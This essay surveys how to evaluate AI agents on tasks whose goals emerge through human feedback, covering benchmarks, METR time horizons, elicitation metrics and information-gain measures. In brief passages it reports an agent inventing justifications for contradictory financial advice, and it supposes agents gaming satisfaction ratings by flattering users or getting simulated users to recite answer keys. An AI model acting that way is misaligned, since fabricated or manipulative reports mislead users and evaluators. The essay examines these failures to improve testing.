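# Evaluating AI agents on tasks whose goals emerge through human feedback

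## What are tasks with emergent goals, and why do benchmarks rarely include them?

A task has an emergent goal when the goal becomes definite only as a person reacts to drafts, options or results. Such tasks are common in creative work, design and research. For example, a studio rebalances a game after people play it, a team redraws an interface after watching someone struggle with it, and a scientist changes direction after seeing the first results. People now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models equipped to act over many steps. Most tests of these agents use a goal that somebody wrote down before the agent began, which this kind of work lacks.

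### One essay, several rounds

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives a small example that shows most of the difficulty. A user asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft has a neutral, formal tone, and after a few lines the user feels that it is wrong but can't say why. They suggest "Maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone they want, but they aren't sure and ask for something different. The next draft is too personal and emotional. The assistant tones it down, and now the essay feels too distant. The user works out what they want only after several more rounds, where a round is one cycle in which the agent shows or asks something and the person reacts. They want an essay that reveals something personal but keeps the emotion in check.

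The user had no preference about tone to share until late in the conversation, when they formed one after reading an overwrought draft and a cold one. This was an unformed preference, one that a person comes to have only after seeing a relevant option.

Suppose the same user also needed to keep the essay under 600 words for a scholarship application but forgot to mention it. That would be a hidden preference, because the user already has it and could state it immediately if asked.

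A revised preference is different because the user states it and later takes it back. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a client who has just bought a first home and had a first child. The client tells an agent about income and goals, and receives a full set of investment and insurance recommendations. After talking to colleagues, the client decides that the original account of goals and risk tolerance was mistaken and asks for something more cautious. The agent cannot reconcile the two accounts. It gives contradictory advice and invents justifications for the risky allocations.

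A clarifying question works well only on hidden preferences. If the agent asks "Is there a word limit?", the user can give a true and final answer. If it asks "What tone do you want?", the user may not know, or worse, may guess, and the agent then treats the guess as a requirement. The new parent would have answered "How much risk can you tolerate?" promptly and sincerely, but the answer would have been wrong a week later. Asking sooner or more carefully would not have helped much, because the agent needed to notice that the answer was no longer true.

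Elicitation means getting a user to state preferences they already hold, usually by asking, while discovery means helping a user form preferences, usually by showing drafts or contrasting options. A question can also help with discovery if it names concrete options ("closer to a confession, or closer to a report?"), because it gives the user something to react to, as a draft does.

An agent that does neither can still look good. The formal first draft was a personal essay about a hard lesson, so a grader who saw only the opening request might well have given it full marks. An agent could improve every sentence of that draft over ten more rounds and get no closer to what the user finally wanted. This is first-request overfitting, where the work fits the opening request well but the eventual goal badly.

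Goals can emerge over months as well as minutes. James Randall, in *Nobody Could Have Written the Ticket* (2026), recounts building the computer opponent for a strategy game. The first version played legal moves, expanded sensibly and never crashed, but it was no fun to play against. Randall deleted it and wrote a new specification, which was possible only because of many games against the failed version. Civilisations that had seemed distinctive in the design documents turned out to play identically by turn 40. AI agents did much of the building, and Randall complains that they carry out a specification too faithfully. Tests don't catch the problem, because a perfect implementation of a dull design passes all the tests that a good design would.

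### Older accounts of the problem

Problems like these predate AI agents. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) contrasted the "tame" problems that science handles well with the "wicked" problems of social policy. It argued that nobody can definitively describe a wicked problem, and that a society whose members hold different values has no undisputed public good by which to judge solutions. An essay is a much milder case, because one user's approval settles whether it succeeds and that user can throw away a bad draft, whereas a city that builds a motorway and finds it didn't want one has to keep it.

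In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), the philosopher Donald Schön applied the idea to individual professionals at work. He described designers who make a move, look at how it has changed the drawing, and see the problem differently as a result.

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) asked nine industrial designers, each with at least five years of experience, to think aloud while they spent two and a half hours designing a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. All nine interpreted the assignment differently and kept altering it as they worked. In the 26th minute, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. This designer was shocked to learn that the train's toilets already worked that way, took on the new goal of changing the toilets as well, and asked to confer with the railway about the assignment. Five judges later gave the designer's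 concept the highest creativity score of the nine and the second-highest score overall.

Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers work on the problem and the solution together, rather than fixing the problem first. In this process, called the co-evolution of problem and solution, a partial solution changes the designers' view of the problem, until the two match. The study involved only nine people in a laboratory with no real client, which is weak evidence for a general law. However, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a later study of working teams, also found that such episodes occurred regularly and that the team leader often initiated them.

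The litter experiment also offers some encouragement to test makers. Newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, and all nine designers thought of collecting them separately. Each believed the idea was original, but all 21 students who had worked on the same assignment in earlier studies had thought of it too. Goals that emerge during the work are therefore sometimes predictable, and test makers may be able to anticipate the ones many people will reach. The five judges also agreed fairly well about overall quality (an alpha coefficient of 0.71, where 1 means perfect consistency) without a list of correct answers.

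Designers rethink a brief as part of their job, but people can also work out what they want while making simple choices. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences as they express them. In some of the experiments, people chose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other. The paper opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and Thaler had used to make the same point. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two correspond to hidden preferences, which already exist and can be discovered with a good question, while the third corresponds to preferences that haven't yet formed.

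Slovic says only that this happens "often", and there are exceptions. The inconsistent gambling choices disappeared in some experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps people's wishes become stable after they have tried several times and seen the consequences, roughly as the essay writer's do. But the penalties could also have taught people to be consistent without helping them learn what they wanted.

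### The parts of a test

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop between its actions and their results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the research group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) uses this setup in its own tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare different agents on the same work. Ordinary code can score programming tasks, because the agent's program either passes the checks or fails them.

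Tasks that involve a user need a more complex test setup. The test's makers list the preferences that the final result should satisfy, and this list serves as the answer key. A user simulator, usually another language model with private instructions, plays the user. An LLM judge, a language model with grading instructions, then marks the result or the conversation.

Kim and colleagues' own test has all of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an existing story, article or drawing, listed the requirements it met, and arranged them in a tree from vague to specific, which served as the answer key. Gemini 3 Flash played the user, who began with a few vague wishes and could voice a more specific one only after the agent's drafts or questions had brought it up. GPT-5.1 judged whether the final piece satisfied the most specific items. The set-up imitates an unformed preference closely enough to test for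 one, but the goal was fixed before the conversation started. The design also assumes that whatever the user has discovered stays discovered, so the simulated user never revises a preference.

### Why benchmarks leave these tasks out

The most obvious reason benchmarks rarely include tasks with emergent goals is that they are hard to grade. A task is fuzzy when it is hard to grade, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the work has met it. Tasks with emergent goals tend to be fuzzy for both reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that benchmarks have to run automatically, quickly and regularly, which restricts them to clean, closed tasks. It compares this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there.

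Randall usefully distinguishes tasks by "whether the acceptance criterion exists outside a human head". Fixing a crash has an external criterion, that the program no longer crashes, however hard the bug may be to fix. Whether a game mechanic is interesting is a matter of human judgment. Randall, who has worked on many products, guesses that well under half of most product teams' backlogs has an external criterion.

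If benchmarks include mainly gradable tasks, they sample real work unevenly. The distortion is probably worst for long tasks, because a project of several months leaves more to decide about what to do than a bug fix does. It probably also makes agents look more capable than they are, because developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can score. Thomas Kwa of METR observed in a January 2026 note that anything automatically gradable can serve as a training environment. Benchmark makers who want gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard.

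Ordinary quality control also tends to keep these tasks out of benchmarks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) had people successfully complete each task at least once, to confirm that it was doable from its instructions. This rule is sensible, because without it an agent's failure might reflect a broken task. But the essay task would fail it, since even a skilled writer could get from "a personal essay about a hard lesson" to the restrained and revealing version only by luck. A test maker can get around the rule by writing the instructions after somebody has finished the real work and the goal is known. The agent is then told at the start what the person had to discover along the way, so the test no longer measures that discovery.

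Tasks with emergent goals also require a lot of human time. METR runs each of its tasks six times per model, about 1,000 runs in all, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. If a person had to read several drafts and react honestly to each one in every run, each model would require about 1,000 human sessions. The same person couldn't simply repeat the task, either. After one session, the essay writer knows what tone they want, so their preference is now hidden rather than unformed, which makes the second agent's task easier.

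Different agents may also lead the same person to want different things. Someone who saw a funny draft in the second round might have ended up wanting a funny essay and been happy with it. That essay would fail against an answer key written for the restrained one. This problem is hard to fix because the person's preference isn't yet formed when the task begins.

Missing context is a related obstacle. In 2025 Epoch AI asked why nobody had fully automated email, when language models could already write a decent message faster than any human. Its answer was that real tasks depend on context the model doesn't have. To reply to a message about a possible job, an AI would need the recipient's calendar and would have to know whether the recipient was interested. Access to the calendar is easy to arrange, but interest in the job is harder. If the recipient has already decided, the AI lacks a hidden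 preference, which better records or a quick question would supply. But the recipient may only be able to decide by talking to the employer, in which case no records would help.

METR's time horizon, a prominent measure of agent progress, has these limits too. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues modelled the chance of success as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when *t* = *h*. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By Kwa's January 2026 note, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence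 interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Even a time horizon of several hours is measured on tasks that involve no exchanges with a client. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified, and acknowledges that most jobs are neither. Kwa adds that most months-long human tasks require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer as to which, because METR has "no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human".

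### What the messy tasks show

Kwa and colleagues tested whether agents had improved faster on tidy tasks than on other tasks, as the above might suggest, and found no such pattern.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" lists 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than benchmark work, and gives each task one point for every factor present. The factors include limited resources, irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, the need to seek out information, and having no way to check an answer. Each extra point lowered agents' success rates by roughly 8.1% compared with what the length of the task would predict. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both groups, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one.

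This is good evidence that progress extends beyond tidy tasks, which challenges the view that agents will stay bad at emergent goals because those goals are messy. It is weak evidence about emergent goals themselves, because none of the 16 factors describes a goal that changes as a person reacts. The closest factor covers tasks whose instructions leave out part of the scoring rule, such as the weights in a trade-off between two objectives. That rule is still fixed, so the agent faces something like a hidden preference with nobody to ask about it. Tasks with changing environments also have fixed goals. No task in the study required cooperation with a person, and code scored every task.

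The tasks were not very messy, either, averaging 3.2 points out of 16, with none above 8. The study estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying the trend to such work means extrapolating beyond every task in the data, and to a difficulty that the scale does not measure. The models are also old, as the analysis stops at early 2025. METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

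When Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts, they saw that the models of the time struggled without clear feedback and often failed to look for information that would have helped. In one task, the agents knew that documentation for an interface was available, but they typically guessed how the interface worked first and read the documentation only after an error. A user who thinks a draft is slightly off does not produce an error message, so an agent with the same habit would keep polishing the draft without asking the user what is wrong.

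However, tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for agents. In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task about finding a fact in a collection of files, scrambled the file names and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 kept searching for that exact phrase even though the document was the "ARA report", a small example of first-request overfitting. With the vaguer question, it searched more broadly and found the file more often.

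METR's *Research Update* (2025) also scored agents' code by human judgement, comparing automatic test results with a reviewer's opinion of whether a project could accept the code without substantial extra work. METR reports that agents performed substantially worse by the human standard. A reviewer's criteria are partly unwritten, so this evaluation is closer to the essay than anything in the main suite. But the reviewer judged finished work, and the agent had no chance to revise it in response.

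## How can good elicitation be measured?

METR's reviewer judged code that the agent had already finished, so the result couldn't show how much a conversation would have improved the code. A test of elicitation has to include the conversation and measure what it achieved. Five obvious measures are the number of preferences the agent uncovered, the number the final result satisfies, the user's effort, the user's satisfaction, and the agent's accuracy in predicting the user's later choices. An agent can do well on any of these without eliciting well.

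### Five measures and their loopholes

To count the share of preferences uncovered, a test maker needs an answer key and a way to decide whether a question uncovered an item on it. An agent can score well with little skill by asking "Is there anything else I should know?" until a cooperative simulated user has recited its whole brief. Some test makers prevent this in the simulator's instructions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the simulated user may reveal only the one detail that the agent asked about, in under 20 words, and must answer "Can you provide more details?" by asking what the agent needs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" to any question its brief can't answer. These rules work, but they make the simulated user less like a person. Many people give long,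 useful answers to open questions, and an agent that asks such questions well gets no credit for it under these rules.

Uncovering a preference is pointless if the agent then ignores it, so the share of preferences satisfied in the final result matters more than the share uncovered. But an agent can satisfy many preferences by guessing. Most travellers would rather not change planes twice, and an agent that assumes so will usually be right without asking. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATRBench, a benchmark designed to prevent this. It gives an agent everyday errands for a simulated user who has standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded events, but never volunteers them. The agent may ask about them during the errands. Later the user is offline, and the agent has to act correctly alone. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that run against what a helpful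 agent would do by default. They then ran each later task three times with an agent that knew the preference and three times with one that didn't, and kept the task only if the informed agent usually succeeded and the uninformed one usually failed. Of 496 candidate preferences, 284 passed all the checks. This selection makes the simulated users unusual, so the scores are a poor guide to how often an agent would satisfy a typical user.

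User effort is easy to record as rounds, words or minutes, but an agent that never asks anything gets a perfect score. These measures can also disagree. *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* (Chen and Pu, 2007) compared two shopping interfaces in which people reacted to a suggested product with comments such as "cheaper". One interface offered mainly ready-made comments, while the other also let shoppers compose their own. Shoppers who could compose their own needed an average of 4.6 rounds instead of 11.1, but took 5.5 minutes instead of 5, a difference that could be due to chance. They saved no time because each round involved more work.

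Satisfaction ratings can be collected from users without an answer key, but they are easy to influence without improving the work. Pu, Chen and Hu (2012), in *Evaluating recommender systems from the user's perspective*, describe an experiment in which showing people a predicted rating for an item moved their own opinion closer to that rating. In another, people liked the same recommendations more under one label than under a different one. An agent could presumably raise its ratings in the same way, by telling users that it has tailored the draft closely to their wishes.

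The practice of scoring a language model's elicitation on held-out choices (ones it never saw during the conversation) goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). The study gave 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences about one of three things: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a web form should accept. Some wrote a paragraph or labelled examples, while others answered questions from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), a method the study calls generative active task elicitation (GATE). Afterwards each person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted the judgments.

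The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues subtracted what GPT-4 would have scored with no information about the person, which removes the credit for guessing what most people think. They also recorded the gain after every minute and measured the area under the curve, so an agent scored higher if it asked its good questions early. On this measure, GPT-4's questions beat the written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, though many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. People generally found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less.

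Testing an agent against a person's held-out choices can reveal errors that an answer key can't. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but then accepted "user@domain.edu". An agent that had faithfully recorded the stated rule would have got this case wrong, but test makers who used that rule as their answer key would have marked the agent right.

Held-out choices also have weaknesses. They are informative only where people differ, since otherwise there is nothing to elicit. An agent could also do well by making people more predictable. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the share of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the share who said yes after only writing a paragraph. They found no shift, but if the conversations had pushed people in opposite directions, the shifts would have cancelled out. Predicting people's choices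 also doesn't necessarily help them. Pu and colleagues describe a comparison of six recommendation algorithms in which the most accurate predictor produced the fewest suggestions that users found relevant and helpful.

### Comparing three conditions

Suppose an agent talks to a user, produces some work and scores 60 out of 100. It might have asked poor questions, or it might have learned everything it needed and then done the work badly. To find out which, a test maker can run the same task under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets only the initial request. In the second, it can also interact with the user. In the third, it gets the full specification at the start.

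Say the scores are 40 with the first request, 60 with interaction and 80 with the full specification (these numbers are invented). Missing information cost the agent 40 points, and interaction won back 20 of them, so it recovered half the lost ground:

share recovered = (interaction − first request) / (full specification − first request) = (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 50%

The agent loses the last 20 points even when it has all the information, so better questions wouldn't recover them. A second invented agent might score 70, 75 and 95. It scores higher than the first in every condition, but it recovered only a fifth of the points it lost to missing information, so it is the worse elicitor.

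The coding benchmark Ambig-SWE uses these three conditions, and Wu and colleagues use a close variant. Their baseline agents could talk to the user but had no instructions to ask about standing preferences. They tested eight models available in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The baseline agents handled 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks correctly, while agents given the relevant preference directly handled 82.5% to 96.7%. Telling the agents that such questions could be worthwhile helped very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, rising from 20.1% to 32.0% against a ceiling of 96.7%, which closed 11.9 points of a 76.6-point gap, or 15.5%. GPT-5.4 asked almost no questions and fell from 15.0% to 13.3%.

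Wu and colleagues then required the agents to ask one such question in every session. Seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a preference on the answer key, and no model uncovered more than 16% of the preferences. Those seven acted correctly on 70% to 87% of the preferences they uncovered. So the agents could mostly use what they learned, and their main difficulty was knowing what to ask.

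This is partly a result of the benchmark's design. Wu and colleagues wrote the errands without reference to the hidden preferences, to avoid revealing them, and for 28% of the preferences no errand involved the relevant kind of action. They acknowledge that the scores partly reflect each model's prior sense of which preferences are worth asking about. A thoughtful human assistant would also have missed many of these preferences. The full-specification score is a ceiling for acting on known preferences, and the ceiling for discovering them by asking is probably much lower.

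The formula is also unreliable when the conditions barely differ. Scores of 78, 79 and 80 give 50% again, but the one-point gain could easily be noise, so publishing all three scores along with the ratio is safer. A more fundamental problem is that someone must be able to write the full specification before the test begins. That is reasonable when the user's preferences are hidden, but when they are unformed, the specification is at best a guess about what the user would have ended up wanting.

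### First-request overfitting

The three conditions measure how much an agent gained by interacting. A test maker can detect first-request overfitting by scoring the same work twice, once against the opening request and once against the goal the user settles on.

In an invented example, a café owner asks for a one-page website with opening hours, a map, a photo gallery, a dark background and an animated banner. After seeing some drafts, the owner no longer cares about the background or the banner, and turns out to want seven other things, including large type, a phone number at the top and a page that loads quickly on an old phone. The final goal has ten requirements, three of them from the original request.

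The first draft has everything in the opening request except the banner. By luck, it also loads quickly and has the phone number at the top. One agent responds to feedback by polishing this draft and adding the banner, which slows the page. Another agent notices what the owner is reacting to and rebuilds the page.

| Version | Opening request | Settled goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | +30 points |
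| Polished draft | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | +60 points |
| Rebuilt page | 3 of 5 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | −30 points |

Polishing raised the score on the opening request by 20 points but lowered the score on the settled goal by 10. A grader who had only the opening request would have ranked the three versions in the reverse of the correct order.

A positive difference doesn't prove overfitting, because the later requirements may just be harder. The full-specification condition helps tell these explanations apart. If the agent meets only four of the ten requirements even with the whole list from the start, it lacks the skill to build the page. If it meets nine, it was able to build the right page but stayed too close to the first request. The test maker also has to write down the opening requirements before the conversation starts, because it is easy to decide in hindsight that the owner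 meant large type all along.

An agent can also fail in the opposite direction, by obeying the latest comment and losing what earlier comments established. This could be called latest-comment overfitting. Suppose the café owner says the rebuilt page could be a bit more cheerful. The agent redoes all the text in a small decorative typeface and replaces the phone number with a cartoon. The page is more cheerful, as the owner asked, but it now meets seven of the ten requirements instead of nine. An agent could satisfy every comment this way and never get closer to the goal. To catch this, the test has to re-score all the requirements after every round, except any the user has withdrawn.

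### Which question was worth asking?

So far the measures have graded results, but a good question can get an unlucky answer and a bad one can get a lucky one. It is also possible to grade the question itself, by working out in advance how much the answer should help. The usual measure is expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. It is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty, on average:

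EIG(*x*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *y*)]

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, θ is what the user wants, and E is an average over the possible answers. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, equal to −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the possibilities. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions needed to identify the right one.

Suppose an agent has four designs for a settings page, A, B, C and D. The user would be happy with exactly one of them, and the agent considers each equally likely. Only A and B have a sidebar. If the agent asks "Do you want a sidebar?", either answer leaves two designs, so its uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1 and it gains 1 bit of information. If it asks "Is it A?", there is a one-in-four chance that the answer leaves one design (0 bits) and a three-in-four chance that it leaves three (1.58 bits). The average remaining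 uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the agent gains only 0.81 bits on average.

Now suppose the agent asks, "Would you prefer hierarchical or flat navigation?" A and B are hierarchical and C and D are flat, so this question would be as good as the sidebar question if the user understood the terms. But the user doesn't, and picks an answer at random. That answer is equally likely whichever design the user would like, so all four designs remain equally likely and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the user says "I don't know".

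An equivalent way of writing the formula makes it easier to see why:

EIG(*x*) = H(*y*) − E[H(*y* | θ)]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's goal were known. For the navigation question, both are 1 bit, so the difference is zero. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which a model has to guess a famous person. The question "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because a player who knows that the person is Barack Obama still can't answer it. An agent that considered only how unpredictable the answers were would rate the two questions about equally.

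Pu and colleagues describe a real case of this in film recommendation. An experiment used historical ratings to compare ways of choosing which films to ask new users about. One method picked the films that divided opinion most, since those ratings would be the most revealing. Users had rated fewer than two of 30 such films. When the experimenters chose films related to ones a user had already rated, the figure was up to 20.

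The question "What type of unique tone?" in the essay example failed for the same reason. The formula also applies to drafts, so an agent can show two drafts that different kinds of user would react to differently, and learn from the user's response.

Information gain ignores how much the answer matters. If the user would be almost equally happy with any of the four designs, the sidebar question still gains 1 bit, but it isn't worth interrupting anyone to ask it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use an older idea from decision theory to deal with this. If *b* is the agent's current belief about what the user wants and U(θ, *a*) is how good action *a* would be for a user who wants θ, then the value of acting now is that of the best available action:

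V(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) U(θ, *a*)

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do once it has the answer:

VoI(*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*) V(*b* after *y*) − V(*b*)

The agent should ask only if the expected gain from asking exceeds *c*, the burden on the user of answering. Suppose the right design is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Guessing now has an expected value of 0.25. After the sidebar question, the agent can guess between two designs, which has an expected value of 0.5, so the question is worth 0.25. If *c* is 0.05, the agent should ask. But if a wrong design is worth 0.95, asking raises the expected value from 0.9625 to 0.975. The question is then worth 0.0125, which is less than *c*, so the agent should build a design without asking.

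Looking only one question ahead can mislead, as the same example shows. "Is it A?" also raises the chance of picking the right design from 25% to 50%, because the agent learns the answer a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among the other three. The difference appears only after the agent asks another question.

| Question | Information gain | Chance of the right design afterwards | After one more good question |
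|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want a sidebar?" | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| "Is it A?" | 0.81 bits | 50% | 75% |
| "Hierarchical or flat?", answered at random | 0 bits | 25% | 50% |

Both ideas help agents as well as the people who grade them. When Choudhury and colleagues had language models choose questions by estimated information gain, the models' success rate at Twenty Questions was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when they were simply prompted to play. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in tasks that included guessing games, medical diagnosis and flight choice. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

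As measures, though, both formulas depend heavily on whose beliefs go into them. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often proposed possibilities that contradicted answers it had already received, and became too confident too early. If a test used such a model's own beliefs, the model would appear to have little left to learn, and its failure to ask would look sensible. Test makers should therefore supply their own distribution of possible users and estimate of which questions those users can answer. Both formulas also assume that θ exists before the agent asks, which is true of hidden preferences but not of unformed ones.

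### Usefulness against effort

Dong and colleagues treat the user's effort as a drawback. In the October 2025 paper that gave the example of the first-time home buyer, Shen and colleagues object that effort is often part of what makes the work succeed. They describe a student who gets step-by-step homework answers from a language model, finishes quickly and then does badly in later assessments. A data scientist asks for an analysis of a coffee survey and receives a complete report with hundreds of lines of code, so hard to follow that wrong assumptions go unnoticed. A tourist gets a detailed itinerary for a week in Rome, can't find out why the agent chose those sights, and gives up and plans the trip by hand. In each case more of the right kind of involvement would have helped. A mathematics professor has the opposite problem. One of the agent's conjectures is useful, but checking its many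 flawed proofs takes so long that working alone would have been faster. These cases are illustrations of the argument rather than measurements.

Shen and colleagues propose plotting how useful the work is against how much effort the user has put in. With a good collaborator, the work keeps getting more useful as the user puts in more effort, and the user doesn't quit before seeing the benefits. They take three numbers from the curve. Overall utility is the work's best score in any round. Refinement gain is how far that score exceeds the first complete draft's. Usability drop is how much would be lost if the user quit after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

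In a travel-planning test, GPT-4o played a user who had private preferences and up to 30 rounds to convey them. Every model's scores improved at first and levelled off after about five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) scored 0.617 alone and 0.680 with the user. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, did no better with a user than without one, because they tended to get stuck repeating actions.

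The results also show that an agent can have a high refinement gain because its first plan was poor. The largest gain, 0.054, belonged to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose first plan scored only 0.396. Its best plan scored 0.450, so users would have got a better plan from the same model working alone, which scored 0.572. When Shen and colleagues added a step in which the model first considered whether to consult the user, the score of its first plan rose to 0.647 and that of its best to 0.687, but its refinement gain fell to 0.040.

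Overall utility is also generous because it takes the best draft from the whole conversation, and a real user may not know which one that was. With the added step, GPT-4o's first complete plans averaged 0.497, its best plans 0.544 and its final plans 0.492. Some of the gap between the best and final plans is inevitable, since the best plan is the highest of many noisy scores. But a user who kept the last plan would, on average, have gained nothing from the rounds after the first draft. Latest-comment overfitting could explain this, as could the repeated actions.

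Usability drop measures something the other metrics don't, which is the share of the final score a user would lose by leaving when progress stalls. Claude Sonnet 4 reached nearly the same best score with the added step (0.681) as without it (0.680), but its usability drop was 35% with the step and 21% without it. An impatient user would therefore be better off with the simpler agent, even though a patient user would notice no difference.

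The plateau at five rounds is hard to interpret. Pu and colleagues report a similar one in film recommenders, where a system's average prediction error fell from 0.94 after one rating to 0.76 after five, but only to 0.69 after fifteen. The simulated traveller may have had little left to reveal after five rounds, or the agents may have failed to draw out or use what remained. A full-specification condition would have separated these explanations. Shen and colleagues also used a single domain, simulated users and models that are now well behind the best, so their method of drawing the curve is likely to stay useful longer than their specific results.

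### When there is no answer key

Real users can say whether they would rather have had something else, even when there is no list of their preferences to check against. Recommender researchers measure this with the switching test. People use the system to choose a product and then look through the whole catalogue, and the researchers count how many change their choice.

Chen and Pu used it in the 2007 experiment on shopping comments. They asked 36 volunteers to find a tablet computer or a digital camera that they would really buy, from catalogues of 55 and 64 products, and then showed them the whole catalogue. Of the 18 people who could write their own comments, 12 kept their choice, compared with only 6 of the 18 who had mainly the ready-made comments. Before seeing the whole catalogue, the volunteers had also rated their confidence that they had found the best product for them, and the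 two groups averaged 4.0 and 3.5 out of 5, respectively. The ratings put the interfaces in the right order, but the average of 3.5 didn't show that two-thirds of the second group would change their minds.

The sample was small, and the test has limits even with a larger one. It treats a switch to a slightly better camera the same as a switch to a far better one. People may stay with their choice because they are tired of looking at cameras, or because the system has talked them into it. Browsing the catalogue can also create new preferences. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which 22 people stated an average of 2.1 preferences at the start and 4.2 by the time they chose, after reacting to examples. Someone who switches may therefore have wanted the other product all along, or may have started wanting it when they saw it. Both count as failures for an agent that is supposed to help people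 discover what they want, since it could have shown them that product earlier.

The test also needs a catalogue of all possible essays, which doesn't exist. A test maker could build a small one by having several agents work from the same opening request, or by taking one conversation in several directions, and then ask users whether they would swap their essay for any of the others. If many would, the agent stopped too early or explored too little. But users may also keep their essays because the alternatives are poor, so a low swap rate is good evidence only if the alternatives are good.

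Another approach is to build the measures from what people say, in their own words, was good or bad. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin et al., 2026) does this with language models. A model first splits each piece of feedback into separate points and links each point to something the agent did. For example, "The agent did not choose iPhone 14/15" is linked to the agent selecting an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu. A model then groups similar points into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. Finally, an LLM judge marks each of the agent's attempts as good, bad or not applicable on every metric.

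Zhu and colleagues check the metrics by measuring coverage and redundancy. Coverage is the share of people's points that match one of the judge's verdicts, with praise matching "good" and criticism matching "bad". Redundancy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match nothing anybody mentioned. If a person makes two points, the judge gives four verdicts, and one pair matches, coverage is 50% and redundancy is 75%. Adding metrics tends to raise both, so the method looks for the least redundant set whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best. The best coverage ranged from 60% on simulated social conversations to 88% on web browsing, and was less than five points lower on feedback that the method hadn't seen. People who checked samples of the intermediate steps fully agreed with 90% to 95% of them, but nobody checked the grouping directly because it involved more than 400 points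 at a time.

The method found problems that were missing from experts' own lists. The original error analysis of one set of web-browsing attempts had no category for poor final answers or summaries, which affected 18% of attempts, or for inefficient searches, which affected 7%. In Collaborative Gym, the environment that Shen and colleagues used for their travel test, the feedback came from people who had worked with the agents. One of the resulting metrics, which nobody had specified in advance, was "Iterative Refinement and Adaptability", and the agents failed it 47% of the time. In the other environments, however, five of the paper's authors wrote the feedback after reading records of what the agents had done.

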